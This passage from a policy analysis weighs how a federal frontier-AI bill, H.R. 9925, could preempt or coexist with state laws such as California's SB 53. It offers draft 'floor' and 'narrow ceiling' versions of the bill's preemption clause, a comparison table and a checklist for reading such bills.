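Under CAN-SPAM, a state can't sue an email sender while a federal case over the same violation is pending. The 2010 consumer finance law, by contrast, lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau join a state's case but gives the bureau no general power to stop it. That makes it harder for a weak federal case to block a strong state one, though a company may have to defend both at once.

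Attorneys general also need a way to learn about violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes H.R. 9925 for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Even with good information, a state that enforces only the federal duties can't do much if those duties are minimal.

### State laws that accept a federal report

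States can reduce duplicate paperwork without giving up their own rules. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a safe harbor.

The mechanism has three steps:

1. The office designates the federal standard by regulation. The standard doesn't have to require reports to California.
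2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow that standard. Complying with it then counts as complying with California's reporting rule, and breaking it violates California law.
3. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation, and California's own rule applies again.

H.R. 9925's reporting rule would probably qualify, since its ordinary deadline is shorter than California's. A developer could then file one report, and California would keep its power to respond if Congress later weakened the federal rule. Companies would get much of the benefit of a ceiling without preemption.

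The clause doesn't require the office to designate anything, and it covers incident reports but not frameworks. California might also stop receiving reports directly, unless its attorney general could get them through the federal system. If a federal law preempted SB 53's reporting rule, no state duty would remain for the federal report to satisfy.

Congress could achieve something similar nationwide by giving developers the right to meet any state filing requirement with a copy of the federal report plus any extra information the state requires. Filings would then follow a standard format, while each state would still decide what developers must disclose.

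### Rewriting section 9(b)

Section 9(b) of H.R. 9925 bars "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, each of which the bill calls a "Covered Subject Area". Rewritten as a floor, it could read:

> (b) A State may adopt and enforce requirements in any Covered Subject Area that add to, or are more protective than, the requirements of this Act. A State requirement is preempted only if a developer cannot comply with both that requirement and this Act.

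As a narrow ceiling, it could read:

> (b) As long as section 4 imposes an enforceable duty on a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, obtain a compliance audit or report a safety incident, no State may enforce against that developer a statute or regulation that sets different terms for the same duty. A State may enforce identical terms with its own penalties. This Act does not preempt any other State law or any claim for damages.

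Company A in the table is the invented developer that counts as "large" under California's law but not under the federal bill.

| State rule | Under the floor | Under the narrow ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| California's framework duty, for the largest developers | Stands | Gives way where it differs, once the federal duty starts |
| California's framework duty, for Company A | Stands | Stands |
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Stands, but the federal deadline is shorter | Gives way once federal reporting starts |
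| Illinois's yearly audits | Stand | Give way where they differ, once federal audits start |
| New York's ownership filings | Stand | Stand |
| California's whistleblower protections | Stand | Stand |
| California's training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Stand | Stand |
| A future 24-hour deadline for all incident reports | Allowed | Barred |
| A future ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Allowed | Allowed |

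The narrow ceiling gives the largest developers one framework, one compliance audit and one set of reporting terms. Its main advantage over the July text is that it preempts less if Congress weakens the bill. If Congress removed the federal audit duty, Illinois's audits would stand under the narrow ceiling. The July text would still bar new state audit duties, because its list of preempted subjects doesn't depend on what the federal law requires.

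Under the narrow ceiling, even a token federal duty would displace a strong state one, so that option also needs a requirement to update the federal standard. The floor is safer for a modest transparency law, which is likely to need strengthening soon.

### A checklist for reading a bill

| Check | Sign that a minimum has become a maximum |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the duties | The bill ends a state duty that has no federal counterpart, or ends it before the federal one starts |
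| 2. Read the preemption clause | States may not add to the federal duties, or the clause covers a much wider subject than those duties do |
| 3. Look for damages suits | The clause bars state "requirements" and no provision preserves lawsuits |
| 4. Look for state remedies | Only the federal government can enforce the duties |
| 5. Look for implied conflicts | The findings praise developers' freedom to choose their safeguards, and no sentence calls the duties a minimum |
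| 6. Check agencies' powers | An agency can displace more state law by regulation |
| 7. Consider other constitutional limits | The bar on state rules survives if a court strikes down the matching federal duty |
| 8. Find the end date | The bar has no end date, or only the states' exceptions expire |
| 9. Weigh the gains and costs | Companies save a little paperwork, and no federal official has decided how safe a model must be |
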